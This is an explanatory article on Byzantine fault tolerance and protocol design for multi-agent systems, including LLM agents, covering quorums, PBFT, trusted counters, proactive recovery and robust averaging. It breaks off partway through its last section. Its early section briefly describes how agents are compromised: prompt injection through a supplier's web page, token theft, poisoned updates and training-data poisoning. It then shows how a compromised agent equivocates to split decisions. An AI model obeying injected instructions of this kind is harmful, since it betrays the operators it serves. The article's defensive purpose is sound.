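# Compromised agents in multi-agent systems: how protocol design limits the damage

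## What a compromised agent is and what a protocol can promise

A multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs, called agents, that each make some of their own decisions and affect one another by exchanging messages or changing something they share, such as a database. An agent can be a server, a warehouse robot, or an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) loosely defines an LLM agent as one or more models connected to memory and tools, working with some autonomy toward a goal. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) adds that each agent may hold private information, and that such agents often communicate in free-form language, whereas older systems used rigid message formats.

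A protocol is the set of rules for how agents deal with one another: who may send what to whom, how many matching votes the group needs before it acts (the quorum), and which actions each agent may take. An honest agent follows the protocol, however good or bad its answers are. A compromised agent is one that somebody else has taken over or altered, so it may do anything within its power. Usage varies, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) groups agents that follow the rules but answer wrongly with agents under an attacker's control, because the other agents cannot tell them apart. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging defences, because an attacker can choose the most damaging lie and when to tell it, while an honest agent's mistakes are not chosen to do harm.

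Suppose a company hands its purchasing to four software agents. The quotes agent collects prices from suppliers' websites, the budget agent checks them, the orders agent places orders and the payments agent pays the invoices. All four vote on which supplier gets each order. A supplier has taken over the quotes agent without the company's knowledge.

### Ways in

The supplier could have compromised the quotes agent in several ways. Agents prove who they are with digital keys or access tokens, and a thief who copies the quotes agent's token can send messages in its name from anywhere. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists token theft, account takeover, malicious updates and compromised plug-ins among the threats to agents. A malicious update might be a new version of the tool that reads price lists, with a built-in preference for one supplier. An attacker can also act earlier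 by poisoning a model's training data with examples that make it favour a brand.

Language-model agents have a weakness of their own called prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in what the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The US standards body NIST calls this agent hijacking when the instructions are in data that the agent takes in while it works. An attacker could hijack the quotes agent, for example, by putting instructions on a supplier's product page.

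Attackers can also compromise robots and sensors physically, for example by taking a delivery robot off the pavement and reprogramming it. Some compromises involve no break-in, because the employee who runs the quotes agent may take a bribe from the supplier to change the agent's settings, or the agent may have belonged from the start to a firm that wanted to harm the company.

A protocol designer can ignore most of these differences, because the rules have to handle whatever the compromised agent then does. The number of agents compromised does matter, though, and it depends on the method of attack. A stolen token gives the attacker one agent, while a poisoned update gives the attacker every agent that installs it.

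### A dead agent and a lying one

The mildest failure is a crash, in which a component stops and sends nothing more. The most severe is a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave arbitrarily, including telling different lies to different components. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors.

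"The Byzantine Generals Problem" handles silence easily by assuming that a general can notice a missing message and by setting a default order, retreat, for any general who hears nothing. The same approach works for the purchasing team. Suppose the budget and orders agents vote for a supplier called Alder, the payments agent votes for Birch, and the quotes agent crashes before voting. The remaining agents all count two votes to one, and Alder gets the order.

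Now suppose the quotes agent is compromised. It sends a vote for Alder to the orders agent and a vote for Birch to the payments agent. The orders agent counts three votes to one for Alder and places the order. The payments agent counts two votes each and, under the team's rule for ties, pays nothing. The company has now ordered goods that it will not pay for, although each message looked ordinary on its own. Sending contradictory messages to different recipients in the same step is called equivocation.

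Agents can compare the messages they received, but an agent can also lie about what it heard. Lamport and colleagues show the problem with three generals. A lieutenant receives an order to attack from his commander, and his fellow lieutenant reports having been told to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the fellow lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases. Adding honest participants resolves the ambiguity. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the standard requirements for agreement, which are 2f+1 participants to survive f crashes and 3f+1 to survive f Byzantine faults, so tolerating one liar takes at least four agents. The number f is the fault limit, the largest number of compromised agents for which the guarantee holds.

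### Safety and liveness

A protocol can guarantee safety, which means that the agents never make a wrong decision, and liveness, which means that they eventually make a decision. It can keep one guarantee while losing the other. For example, a purchasing team that never reaches a decision, and so never buys anything, has safety but not liveness.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction between safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can turn into a run in P. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that produces a run in P. They also proved that every property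 is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

"The team never pays an unapproved supplier" is a safety property, and "every approved request eventually leads to an order" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline, as in "every approved request leads to an order within a day", makes the second a safety property by the formal definition, because once the day has passed without an order, the violation can't be undone. An attacker who can only cause delay can't violate a guarantee that contains the word "eventually", but the delay may still do the company a great deal of harm.

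### Four promises

Research on intrusion tolerance assumes that some intruders will get into a system, whereas older computer security aimed to keep them out. *An Architecture for an Adaptive Intrusion-Tolerant Server* describes "bulletproof" systems as unattainable and calls instead for a system that can diagnose and repair itself while still serving legitimate users, perhaps less well than before. In AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security* now invites funding proposals on a similar question, how well cooperation survives a small number of malicious agents, and on communication protocols as a defence. A designer can offer four kinds of promise, which differ in how much damage they leave.

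**Masking** means that the system's output is the same as if no agent were compromised. For the purchasing team, this would require a quorum of three votes out of four and a round of cross-checking to guard against equivocation. If the three honest agents agree on Alder, the quotes agent cannot block or redirect the order. If they are split, its vote may tip the result. Lamport and colleagues accept this because neither choice can be called bad when the honest participants are almost evenly divided.

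Agreement protocols make honest agents settle on the same value, but they don't ensure that the value is true. If the quotes agent reports the same inflated price to the other three agents, they will agree on it, and the protocol will have worked as designed. To mask the fault, the company would have to let all four agents collect prices separately and then take, say, the median. The agents would then do the same work four times, and the company would lose much of the benefit of having specialists.

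**A time limit on misbehaviour** requires fewer copies of each task than masking does. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) proposes bounded-time recovery, in which the system may produce wrong outputs for at most R seconds after a fault appears. Its outputs are correct over any interval provided that no new fault has appeared during the interval or in the R seconds before it. Masking is roughly the case R = 0. Two copies that disagree are enough to reveal that something is wrong, whereas masking needs enough copies to identify the correct output immediately.

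Chen and colleagues' main example is an aircraft, whose inertia carries it through a brief spell of bad commands. Warehouse stock does the same for a purchasing team. If stock lasts six days, the company can bear at most six days of bad ordering, so with one compromised agent R can be six days. With two it has to be three, because an attacker can hold the second agent back and start it misbehaving just as the system recovers from the first. In general, they recommend R = D/f, where D is the time after which damage sets in and f is the number of compromised agents. The promise suits harms that build up slowly, so it doesn't help with money that has already gone to a fraudster.

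**A limit on authority** works even if nobody notices the compromise. An agent's authority is the set of actions, data and credentials it can use or pass on. The principle of least privilege gives each agent only the minimum it needs for its task. The quotes agent can open suppliers' websites and send messages to its three colleagues, but the bank will refuse any payment instruction from it. The agent can still lie about prices, but the limit provides containment, meaning that the effects of the compromise do not spread beyond the agent where it began, at least not through stolen powers. Delegation is the weak point, because a quotes agent that can persuade the payments agent to pay can get around the bank's refusal. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that where agents hand tasks to one another without firm access control, a single compromised agent can spread unauthorised access through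 the system.

**Detection followed by repair** accepts some loss and aims to stop it recurring, but unlike bounded-time recovery, it sets no deadline. Nichols and colleagues describe a cycle in which defenders detect the breach, isolate the agent, diagnose and repair it, and verify the repair before the agent goes back to work. In the purchasing team, the budget agent might notice that a reported quote does not match the supplier's published price. The operator would then revoke the quotes agent's token, so that other systems stop acting on its requests, and start a fresh copy from a clean template.

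Accusations need proof, however, because a compromised agent can accuse an honest one. A signed message with a false price in it is good evidence, but when a message never arrives, the sender and recipient can blame each other, and Chen and colleagues see no direct way to prove which is at fault. They suggest letting either party declare the path between the two faulty and watching for agents that sit on many faulty paths. A compromised language model is also hard to repair because, as Nichols and colleagues point out, proving a model's intended behaviour is hard even when it is new, and harder after an attack. Discarding the agent and cloning another avoids that problem, but the clone will read the same supplier's web page and could be compromised the same way.

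### What the promises take for granted

Masking and bounded-time recovery both hold only up to f compromised agents, and someone has to choose f in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) rightly objects that the number can grow in a working system, as one agent infects the next or a poisoned component takes effect, and the proofs do nothing to prevent this. But its conclusion that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents is too strong, because a protocol built to tolerate one compromised agent still does what its proof says while only one is compromised. Limits on authority fail more gradually. A second compromised agent adds its own powers to the attacker's, but the limits on the remaining agents still hold.

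Vote counting also depends on each voter being a separate agent. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many agents. If the quotes agent could register two invented colleagues, it would have three votes and reach the quorum by itself. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a logically centralised authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under assumptions about resources and coordination that he calls extreme and unrealistic. Certifying identities is easier for a company with four agents of its own than for an open marketplace of agents. But according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most current deployments let agents borrow the credentials of a person or a service account, which makes it hard to establish afterwards which agent did what.

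A fault limit offers less protection when the same cause can compromise several agents at once. Suppose each of the four agents has a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. Two or more would be compromised in the same year about 6 times in 10,000, so a fault limit of one would rarely be exceeded. If all four instead run on the same model, and the 1 in 100 is the chance of a poisoned update to that model, they would all be compromised together and the limit would be exceeded about 17 times as often. Prompt injection raises the same concern whenever several agents read the same page.

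Finally, some part of the system has to be trusted outright. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as sent and that the receiver knows who sent it. Chen and colleagues rely on network hardware that rations bandwidth even when the computers attached to it are compromised. The purchasing team has to trust whatever counts the votes, checks the tokens and releases the money, along with the person who can change its settings. If the dishonest supplier gains control of either, staying within the fault limit no longer protects the team.

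## Proofs of how many traitors an agreement protocol can survive

The rule that it takes four agents to tolerate one liar came out of aircraft design. In the 1970s NASA was studying fuel-saving airliners with much less natural stability, whose safety would depend on computers constantly adjusting the controls. In 1973 NASA asked SRI, a Californian research institute, to build an experimental computer dependable enough for the job, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa (2017) put the target at less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour on a ten-hour flight. Testing cannot confirm a rate that low, so the designers had to prove it mathematically, as *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) explains.

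SIFT ran each critical task on several processors, typically three, and took a majority vote on the results. This required the processors' clocks to stay within about 50 millionths of a second of each other. Traditionally, each clock read the other two and reset itself to the median of the three. Wensley and colleagues found that one faulty clock can defeat this method. Suppose clock A runs slightly ahead of clock B, and clock C is faulty. C sends A a time slightly ahead of A's own, and sends B a time slightly behind B's own. A and B are then each already at the median of their three readings, so neither adjusts, and they drift apart until the system fails.

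Even without an attacker, a badly degraded electrical pulse can register at different times on two detectors. Wensley and colleagues could not assign a probability to such faults, so they required the clocks to survive the worst possible behaviour, even if it seemed "unrealistically malicious". Because of this requirement, a proof written for worn-out hardware also covers an agent under an attacker's control.

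### Why three generals are not enough

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, stated the problem in general terms. Each of n processors holds a private value, such as its clock reading, and the processors send messages directly to one another. Every honest processor must end up with a list containing one value for each processor. These lists must be identical and must show the real value of every honest processor, but they can show any value for a faulty one.

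Lamport and colleagues reduced this problem to a simpler one, in which one commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Running the procedure once with each general as commander produces the full list.

With three generals, one of them a traitor, the task is impossible. The proof compares three cases.

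| Case | Traitor | What the first lieutenant hears | What the second lieutenant hears | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second lieutenant | Commander: attack. Colleague: "he told me to retreat" | (He is the traitor) | The first attacks |
| 2 | Commander | The same as in case 1 | The same as in case 3 | Both do the same thing |
| 3 | First lieutenant | (He is the traitor) | Commander: retreat. Colleague: "he told me to attack" | The second retreats |

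In case 1 the commander is loyal, so the first lieutenant has to attack. He hears the same messages in case 2, so he attacks there too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant retreats in case 3 and therefore also in case 2. But in case 2 both lieutenants are loyal, and one attacks while the other retreats.

More rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can go on sending each lieutenant whatever that lieutenant would have heard in the other case. Pease and colleagues proved that the impossibility holds even with infinitely many rounds. Lamport and colleagues showed that it also holds for approximate agreement. If three generals could agree to attack within ten minutes of each other, they could also agree on whether to attack, because the commander could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat".

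The general bound follows from a simulation argument. Suppose a protocol let six agents cope with two traitors. Three generals could then each simulate two agents. A single treacherous general would control two of the six agents, which the protocol tolerates, so the four agents simulated by loyal generals would agree, and the loyal generals could copy their decision. Since three generals can't cope with one traitor, the six-agent protocol can't exist. The same argument works for any number of traitors f, so the number of agents N must be at least 3f+1.

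In later notes on Pease and colleagues' paper, Lamport recalls that engineers had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault. Word that this was wrong spread slowly. A former Boeing engineer told him in 1997 that the company's passenger-aircraft designers had known of the problem since 1986, but its military and space-station teams had not understood it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

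### What a fourth general adds

With four generals, two rounds of messages are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each takes the majority of the three versions he has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the true order twice, once from the commander and once from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they heard, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same result.

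This fixes the purchasing team's split vote, in which the quotes agent told the orders agent "Alder" and the payments agent "Birch". Suppose it also told the budget agent "Alder". After the three honest agents share what they were told, each has two reports of Alder and one of Birch, so they all record its vote as Alder. They can agree on this without knowing which vote it intended.

Lamport and colleagues extend the method to more traitors by having every lieutenant act as commander for the message he received, and so on for f+1 rounds. By their formula, the number of messages in the last round alone grows from 6 with one traitor among four generals to 120 with two among seven and 3,024 with three among ten. They assume that every general can send messages directly to every other, which many networks don't allow.

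### What signatures change

In the three-general proof, the traitor lies about what somebody else said. Digital signatures prevent this because anyone can check a signature but only the signer can produce it. If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can exchange the signed orders and see that the commander is a traitor. They then apply the same rule for contradictory orders, such as retreating.

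Lamport and colleagues' protocol for passing on an order works with any number of traitors if messages are signed. Lamport's later notes give 2f+1 as the number of processors needed to tolerate f traitors with signatures. These results are consistent because they concern different tasks. Honest agents can agree on what each voter said even when most voters are traitors, but the result of a majority vote is then unreliable.

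In an aircraft, a signature only has to be something that a random malfunction is very unlikely to produce, so a simple calculation is enough. Lamport complains in his notes that engineers overlooked this and kept building 3f+1 systems because they thought signatures took a lot of computation. Protecting against a compromised agent, however, requires real cryptography and keys that the attacker has not stolen.

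Signatures don't reduce the number of rounds needed to reach agreement. Suppose there are four generals, and the commander and one lieutenant are traitors. In the first round, the commander sends a signed order to attack to both loyal lieutenants and secretly gives his accomplice a signed order to retreat. In the second round, the accomplice shows the retreat order to only one of the loyal lieutenants. If the protocol stopped there, that lieutenant would hold contradictory orders and retreat, while the other would attack. A third round lets him show the retreat order to the other loyal lieutenant.

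The accomplice can't repeat the trick in the third round, because an order then needs three signatures. With two traitors, at least one signer must be loyal and has already sent the order to everybody. In general, f+1 rounds are enough for f traitors, and *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency* (Fischer and Lynch, 1982) proves that they are also necessary in the worst case. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, gives a version of the theorem that holds even if agents only crash. Protocols that use random choices can finish in a constant number of rounds on average, although a run can still take f+1 rounds.

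### When messages can be late

All these protocols assume that a lieutenant who has heard nothing by a certain time can conclude that nobody sent him anything. That is reasonable for processors wired together in an aircraft, but on the internet an attacker can delay an honest machine's messages until the others stop waiting for them. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) points out that this is generally easier than taking over the machine. Earlier practical systems excluded machines that seemed faulty, so an attacker could get honest machines removed from the group by delaying their messages.

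Without a reliable deadline, the requirement returns to 3f+1 members, even with signatures. The group must be able to act after hearing from N−f of its N members, because the f compromised members might never answer. But the silent members might be honest ones with slow connections, in which case f of the members who answered are compromised. The N−2f honest answers must outnumber the f dishonest ones, so N must be greater than 3f.

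*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* recounts that Dolev and colleagues, building on work by Fischer and colleagues, proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement when message delays have no upper bound, even if the only possible fault is one agent stopping.

The first half of the proof shows that at least one starting position leaves the outcome open. Suppose the purchasing team's four agents choose between Alder and Birch by a fixed procedure that survives one crash. If all four start out preferring the same supplier, they must choose it. If their starting preferences are switched from Alder to Birch one agent at a time, and each starting position has a fixed outcome, then the outcome must flip between two positions that differ in only one agent's preference. But if that agent crashes before sending anything, the other three can't tell the two positions apart and must choose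 the same supplier in both. So the outcome from at least one starting position isn't fixed and depends on timing. The rest of the proof shows that the outcome can stay open forever if the right message is delayed each time.

The result rules out a guarantee of agreement, but a network that always delays exactly the message needed to prevent agreement is rare. Designers can use random choices, which make endless delay vanishingly unlikely, or assume that the network eventually delivers messages promptly enough. Castro and Liskov's protocol takes the second approach. Its safety never depends on timing, and its liveness requires only that message delays do not keep growing faster than the protocol's waiting times.

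### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, step by step

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, keeps identical copies of a service on several machines, called replicas. The copies stay identical if the replicas start in the same state, carry out the same requests in the same order and always compute the same result from the same input. Agreeing on the order is the hard part. Suppose the four purchasing agents each keep a copy of the company's order book, and two requests arrive, one to buy from Alder and one to buy from Birch. If the budget covers only one, the request listed first gets the money.

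At any time one replica is the leader and the others are backups. With N = 3f+1 replicas, a request goes through these steps:

1. The person or program making the request sends it to the leader.
2. In the **pre-prepare** phase, the leader gives the request the next free number and sends this proposal to the backups. A backup rejects the proposal if it has already accepted a different request with that number from this leader.
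3. In the **prepare** phase, each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other replicas. A replica that holds the proposal and 2f matching prepare messages has the support of 2f+1 replicas. Castro and Liskov call such a request "prepared", and the messages form a certificate.
4. In the **commit** phase, each replica with a certificate announces the fact. Once a replica has 2f+1 matching announcements, counting its own, it carries out the request, after finishing all those with lower numbers.
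5. The requester waits for f+1 identical replies from different replicas. At most f replicas are lying, so at least one of the replies is honest.

The protocol's safety depends on any two quorums sharing at least one honest replica. Each quorum has 2f+1 members, so two quorums have 4f+2 members if shared replicas are counted twice. There are only 3f+1 replicas, so at least (4f+2) − (3f+1) = f+1 of them belong to both quorums. At most f replicas are compromised, so at least one shared replica is honest. With four replicas (f = 1), a quorum is three, and any two quorums share at least two replicas, at least one of which is honest.

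If the compromised quotes agent is the leader, it can propose Alder as request number 7 to the budget and orders agents, and Birch as number 7 to the payments agent. The budget and orders agents each send a prepare message for Alder, which together with the leader's proposal makes three supporters. The payments agent has only the leader's proposal and its own prepare message for Birch. Birch can't get a certificate because it needs one more supporter, and the two honest agents that have accepted Alder will not back a second request with the same number.

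The commit phase is needed when the leader changes, because the certificate rules out a rival request only under the same leader. Without this phase, the replicas would carry out requests as soon as they had a certificate. The payments agent might obtain one for Alder, place the order and lose its connection before the budget and orders agents had received enough messages to form theirs. The remaining three agents would then replace the leader. The quotes agent would keep quiet about the certificate, the other two would not know about it, and the new leader could give number 7 to Birch.

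Waiting for commit messages closes this gap. No one places the Alder order until three replicas have said they hold the certificate. At least two of those three are honest, and any three replicas that later choose a fresh start include at least one of those two.

### Changing the leader

A compromised leader can also do nothing. Each backup starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the backup has carried out the request, the backup stops taking part under the current leader and sends all the others a signed message asking for a new leader, along with the certificates it has collected.

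The next replica in a fixed rotation becomes leader once it has 2f+1 such messages, including its own. For each number still in question, it proposes again the request with the most recent certificate, and it fills any gap with an empty request. It also sends the backups the messages it used to make these choices, so they can repeat the calculation and refuse a leader that got it wrong.

A compromised backup can't keep forcing leader changes by itself, because each change needs requests from at least f+1 replicas. Compromised replicas still get turns as leader, but at most f in a row. The waiting time doubles after each failed attempt, so an honest leader eventually gets enough time to finish. An attacker can therefore slow the purchasing team only temporarily, unless it can also keep disrupting the network.

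Lamport and colleagues warn that informal reasoning about such algorithms is unusually likely to go wrong, and say they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Castro and Liskov gave a formal proof in *A Correctness Proof for a Practical Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant Replication Algorithm* (1999). They also built a replicated file system that ran only 3% slower than a standard one in normal operation. The software did not yet implement changes of leader, so this figure does not show how fast the system would run under attack. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov measured systems of four and seven replicas, which ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file systems without replication.

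Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance is known largely for its modest overhead. A blog post of the same name by muratbuffalo (2020) calls it the grandfather of most later protocols of its kind, including some for blockchains.

None of this protects against a flaw that all the replicas share. Castro and Liskov recommend giving replicas different operating systems, administrators and passwords, and possibly software written by separate teams. But separate teams often make similar mistakes, as muratbuffalo notes, so four programs may not fail as independently as the fault limit requires.

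### Saving replicas with a trusted counter

PBFT needs such large quorums because a compromised replica can equivocate, sending conflicting messages to different replicas. A tamper-resistant chip in each replica can prevent this. The chip holds a signing key and a counter that only goes up, and it attaches the next counter value to every message it signs. An attacker who controls the rest of the machine can still choose what to send, but can't produce two different signed messages with the same counter value.

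The group then needs only 2f+1 replicas, with quorums of f+1. If f replicas stay silent, the other f+1 can still act. Any two quorums share at least one member, because their sizes add up to 2f+2 and there are only 2f+1 replicas. In ordinary PBFT, one shared member would not be enough, because it could be compromised. The chip prevents even a compromised member from telling the two quorums different things under the same stamp.

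The receivers also have to process each sender's messages in counter order and refuse to skip any. Otherwise a compromised replica could sign a commit message for Alder and then leave it out when a new leader asks for its history. Strict ordering reveals the omission because the message's counter number is missing from the history.

The chips reduce the number of replicas needed by one for each tolerated traitor, so the purchasing team could use three agents instead of the four it needs now. But safety then depends on every chip. An attacker who breaks one replica's chip can make that replica equivocate again, and it may be the only replica the two quorums share.

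### Cleaning replicas on a schedule

PBFT's fault limit originally applied to the whole life of the system. If an attacker needs a month to break into each replica, a four-replica system exceeds its limit of one faulty replica in the second month. Waiting for signs of trouble is risky, because a compromised replica can behave correctly until the attacker controls enough replicas to exceed the limit.

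The protocol in Castro and Liskov's 2002 paper periodically restores every replica, whether or not anyone suspects it has been compromised, a technique called proactive recovery. A hardware timer, which an attacker can't change remotely, interrupts the replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory. That program saves the replica's data, restarts the machine and checks that its software is the correct version, fetching a clean copy from other replicas if necessary. The replica also changes the secret keys it uses to authenticate messages, so an attacker who copied the old ones can no longer impersonate it.

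A recovering replica may have been honest all along, so it keeps its records and continues to take part while it recovers. Discarding an honest replica's memory would be as bad as losing the replica. Whenever replicas change keys, they also discard the votes they have collected for any unfinished certificate. Otherwise, a certificate could slowly accumulate votes from more than f replicas, each cast while its sender was compromised.

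The limit f now applies to a window of time, which Castro and Liskov say can be as short as a few minutes. The protocol survives even if an attacker compromises every replica several times over the years, as long as no more than f are compromised within any one window. An attacker who needs a month for each break-in therefore gets no closer to exceeding the limit.

The scheme is much weaker against an attacker who has found a flaw in the correct software, because restoring the software restores the flaw. If all the replicas share the flaw, the attacker may compromise them all within one window. Recovery also does not undo the theft of information. Castro and Liskov say that a faulty replica may leak the data it holds, and every extra replica that reads the data is another place to steal it from.

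### Who gets a vote, and on what

Quorums also need protection against Sybil attacks, and Douceur explained why the substitutes for a trusted authority fail. One substitute requires every applicant to prove it has its own resources, for example by solving a computing puzzle, but the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine. An attacker with eleven times that machine's power can therefore pass as eleven members, one more than a group of 31 with a fault limit of ten can tolerate.

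Applicants must also solve their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one computer to solve them one after another and register any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because if q recommendations are enough to join, q compromised members can admit as many fake identities as they like. PBFT avoids the problem by starting from a fixed list of replicas and their keys, so whoever controls the list has to be trustworthy.

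Genuine members can still agree on a false price. Taking the median of several sources helps, but Lamport and colleagues point out that the members must first run the agreement protocol on each source's reading, because a faulty source can give different members different readings. If at most f of 2f+1 readings are false, the median is either a true reading or lies between two true ones. This method works for numbers, and only when the sources are separate.

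PBFT will also carry out harmful requests, such as a compromised user's request to overwrite a shared file with rubbish, on every replica and in the same order. Castro and Liskov rely on access control to limit this damage. All honest replicas apply a permission change at the same point in the sequence of requests, so the operator can revoke a misbehaving user's access consistently across them.

Replicas must also compute identical results, which can be difficult. Honest replicas would disagree even on the time of a change, because their clocks differ slightly, so the leader proposes a time and the others check it. The problem is larger for language-model agents, because two honest copies may word the same answer differently and so never produce matching votes. Designers must either reduce the answers to a fixed set of choices before the vote, or have one agent write the text and the others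 vote on whether to accept it.

### Proving who broke the rules

PBFT guarantees nothing once the number of faulty agents exceeds its limit. Suppose the attacker controls both the quotes agent and the budget agent. They can vote for Alder as request number 7 in their messages to the orders agent, and for Birch as number 7 in those to the payments agent. Each honest agent then counts three votes, including its own, and acts, which leaves the company with two contradictory order books.

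The same overlap that normally prevents this can identify the culprits afterwards. If replicas sign their votes, the orders agent holds three signatures for Alder and the payments agent holds three for Birch. Anyone who compares the two sets will find that the quotes and budget agents signed both, which no honest replica would do. In general, two conflicting decisions with 2f+1 signatures each expose at least f+1 replicas, or more than a third of the group. The evidence can't implicate an honest replica whose key is safe. A protocol that guarantees such evidence whenever honest agents reach conflicting decisions is called accountable.

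Traitors are harder to identify after a change of leader, because a replica may legitimately support different requests under different leaders. Suppose 2f+1 replicas signed commit messages for request Alder, and the next leader put request Birch in the same place based on 2f+1 signed reports that mention no certificate for Alder. At least f+1 replicas signed both a commit message and a report that contradicts it. The honest replicas can prove this only if they kept both the commit messages and the reports, so a system that deletes old messages to save space may have deleted the evidence.

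The version of PBFT that Castro and Liskov built in 1999 would not have produced most of this evidence, because it replaced most signatures with message authentication codes to save time. On the computers of the time, a signature took 43 thousandths of a second to make, while a code took about 10 millionths. The sender and receiver make these codes with a secret they share. The receiver can therefore check that a message is genuine but can't prove it to anyone else, because the receiver could have made the code itself. Holding agents accountable requires signed votes, which take longer to compute.

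An accountable protocol can prove that an agent signed contradictory messages, but not that it stayed silent. The two compromised agents could therefore keep the team from reaching a quorum by withholding their votes, and leave no proof against themselves. The evidence also can't reverse a payment, but it lets the company remove the right agents and deters operators who have a deposit or a contract to lose. A signature identifies only the key that made it, so if the supplier stole the budget agent's key without touching its software, the proof would still point to the budget agent.

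## Proofs for networks where agents hear only their neighbours

The purchasing team's four agents can all message one another, but a warehouse robot with a short-range radio receives messages only from the robots near it. A communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others, and in a large system many pairs usually have no direct link. Robots and sensors often need to agree on numbers, such as a speed or the coordinates of a meeting point, which they can do by a simpler method than voting.

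### Averaging, and the robot that never moves

In averaging consensus, every agent sends its current value to its neighbours in each round, then replaces it with a weighted average of its own value and the values it received, using positive weights that add up to one. If every agent follows this rule and the graph is connected, meaning that a message can get from any agent to any other by some route, their values converge on a single number. Agents don't need to know who is in the network beyond their neighbours.

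Suppose five robots must agree on a meeting point along an aisle. Four honest robots propose points 10, 12, 14 and 16 metres from the loading door. The fifth is compromised and proposes 50 metres in every round. For simplicity, all five hear one another and the honest robots weight every proposal equally. After one round, the honest robots all propose the mean, 20.4 metres, which is already beyond any of their original proposals. The next round takes them to 26.3 metres, and each later round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50. After ten rounds they are at 46 metres.

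The compromised robot doesn't need a central position to do this. With fewer links, the drift takes longer but ends at the same value, because the compromised robot is the only one that never adjusts its value.

### How many paths exact agreement needs

Agreement protocols for fully linked groups catch liars by having agents compare what they heard. When some agents are not directly linked, those reports have to pass through other agents, who may change them. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved when exact agreement is still possible. The compromised agents must be fewer than a third of the total, as in fully linked groups, and also fewer than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the number of independent paths, sharing no agents along the way, that the network guarantees between any two agents. Tolerating f compromised agents therefore requires more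 than 2f independent paths between every pair.

If there is one liar and two paths from robot A to robot B deliver contradictory versions of A's unsigned message, B cannot tell which path the liar is on. A third path gives B a majority. The condition applies to two-way links. Tseng and Vaidya (2012) point out in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that it isn't necessary when some links are one-way.

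To tell which reports came by independent paths, a robot needs a map of at least part of the network, and it may not have one. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) consider algorithms that rely on such a map unsuitable for large networks whose links keep changing, and add that these algorithms tend to need a lot of computation. They wanted a rule that uses only what an agent hears from its neighbours.

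### Dropping the extremes

This work built on an idea from *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, a 1986 paper by Dolev, Lynch and colleagues on fully linked groups. Each agent discards the f highest and f lowest values, then averages values selected from the rest. Algorithms of this kind are called mean-subsequence-reduced, or MSR.

In the five-robot example with f = 1, an honest robot's result stays between 12 and 14 whatever the liar reports. If the liar reports 50, the honest robot has the values 10, 12, 14, 16 and 50. It discards 10 and 50 and averages the rest to get 14. If the liar reports 0, the robot discards 0 and 16 and gets 12. If the liar reports a number between 10 and 16, the robot discards 10 and 16 and averages 12, 14 and the liar's number, which also gives a result between 12 and 14.

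In general, a value above the whole honest range can survive only if more than f of the received values lie above that range, and only f compromised agents could send such values.

Equivocation doesn't help the liar much either. The liar can tell one robot 50 and another 0, which leaves them two metres apart, but the honest robots started up to six metres apart. After another round the gap is at most two-thirds of a metre. Dolev and colleagues proved that the gap at least halves every round if the group has at least 3f+1 members. The agents may never hold exactly the same number, but they can get as close as they like. They can do this even when message delays have no upper bound and no protocol can guarantee exact agreement, although Dolev and colleagues' algorithm for that setting needs more than 5f members.

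LeBlanc and colleagues extended the rule to networks where some agents aren't directly connected. Each agent trims the values its neighbours send and averages the rest with its own. The limit f can now apply to each neighbourhood separately, so a big network may contain far more than f compromised agents if they are spread thinly enough. The goal is for honest agents' values to stay within the range they started in and to converge. Staying in range matters if, for example, the robots know that the aisle is clear between 10 and 16 metres. By the counting argument above, trimming keeps honest values in range in any graph, but convergence is harder to guarantee.

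### Why a well-connected network can get stuck

For example, six robots could form two teams of three, with each robot hearing its two teammates and one partner in the other team. Three independent paths then connect any two robots, which is enough for exact agreement even if one robot lies.

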